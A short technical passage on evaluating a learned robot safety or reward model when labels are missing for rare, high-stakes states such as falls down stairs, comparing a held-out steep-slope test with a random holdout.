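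Real labels are often missing from the states that matter most. An engineer can easily label a robot's safety on ground it crosses every day, but may have no labels for falls down a staircase. Holding out the steepest labeled slopes would be a closer test of the model's error on stairs than holding out a random sample of the labeled data. The error on the stairs could still be much larger, because neither the totals nor the labels limit how the heads divide the reward there.
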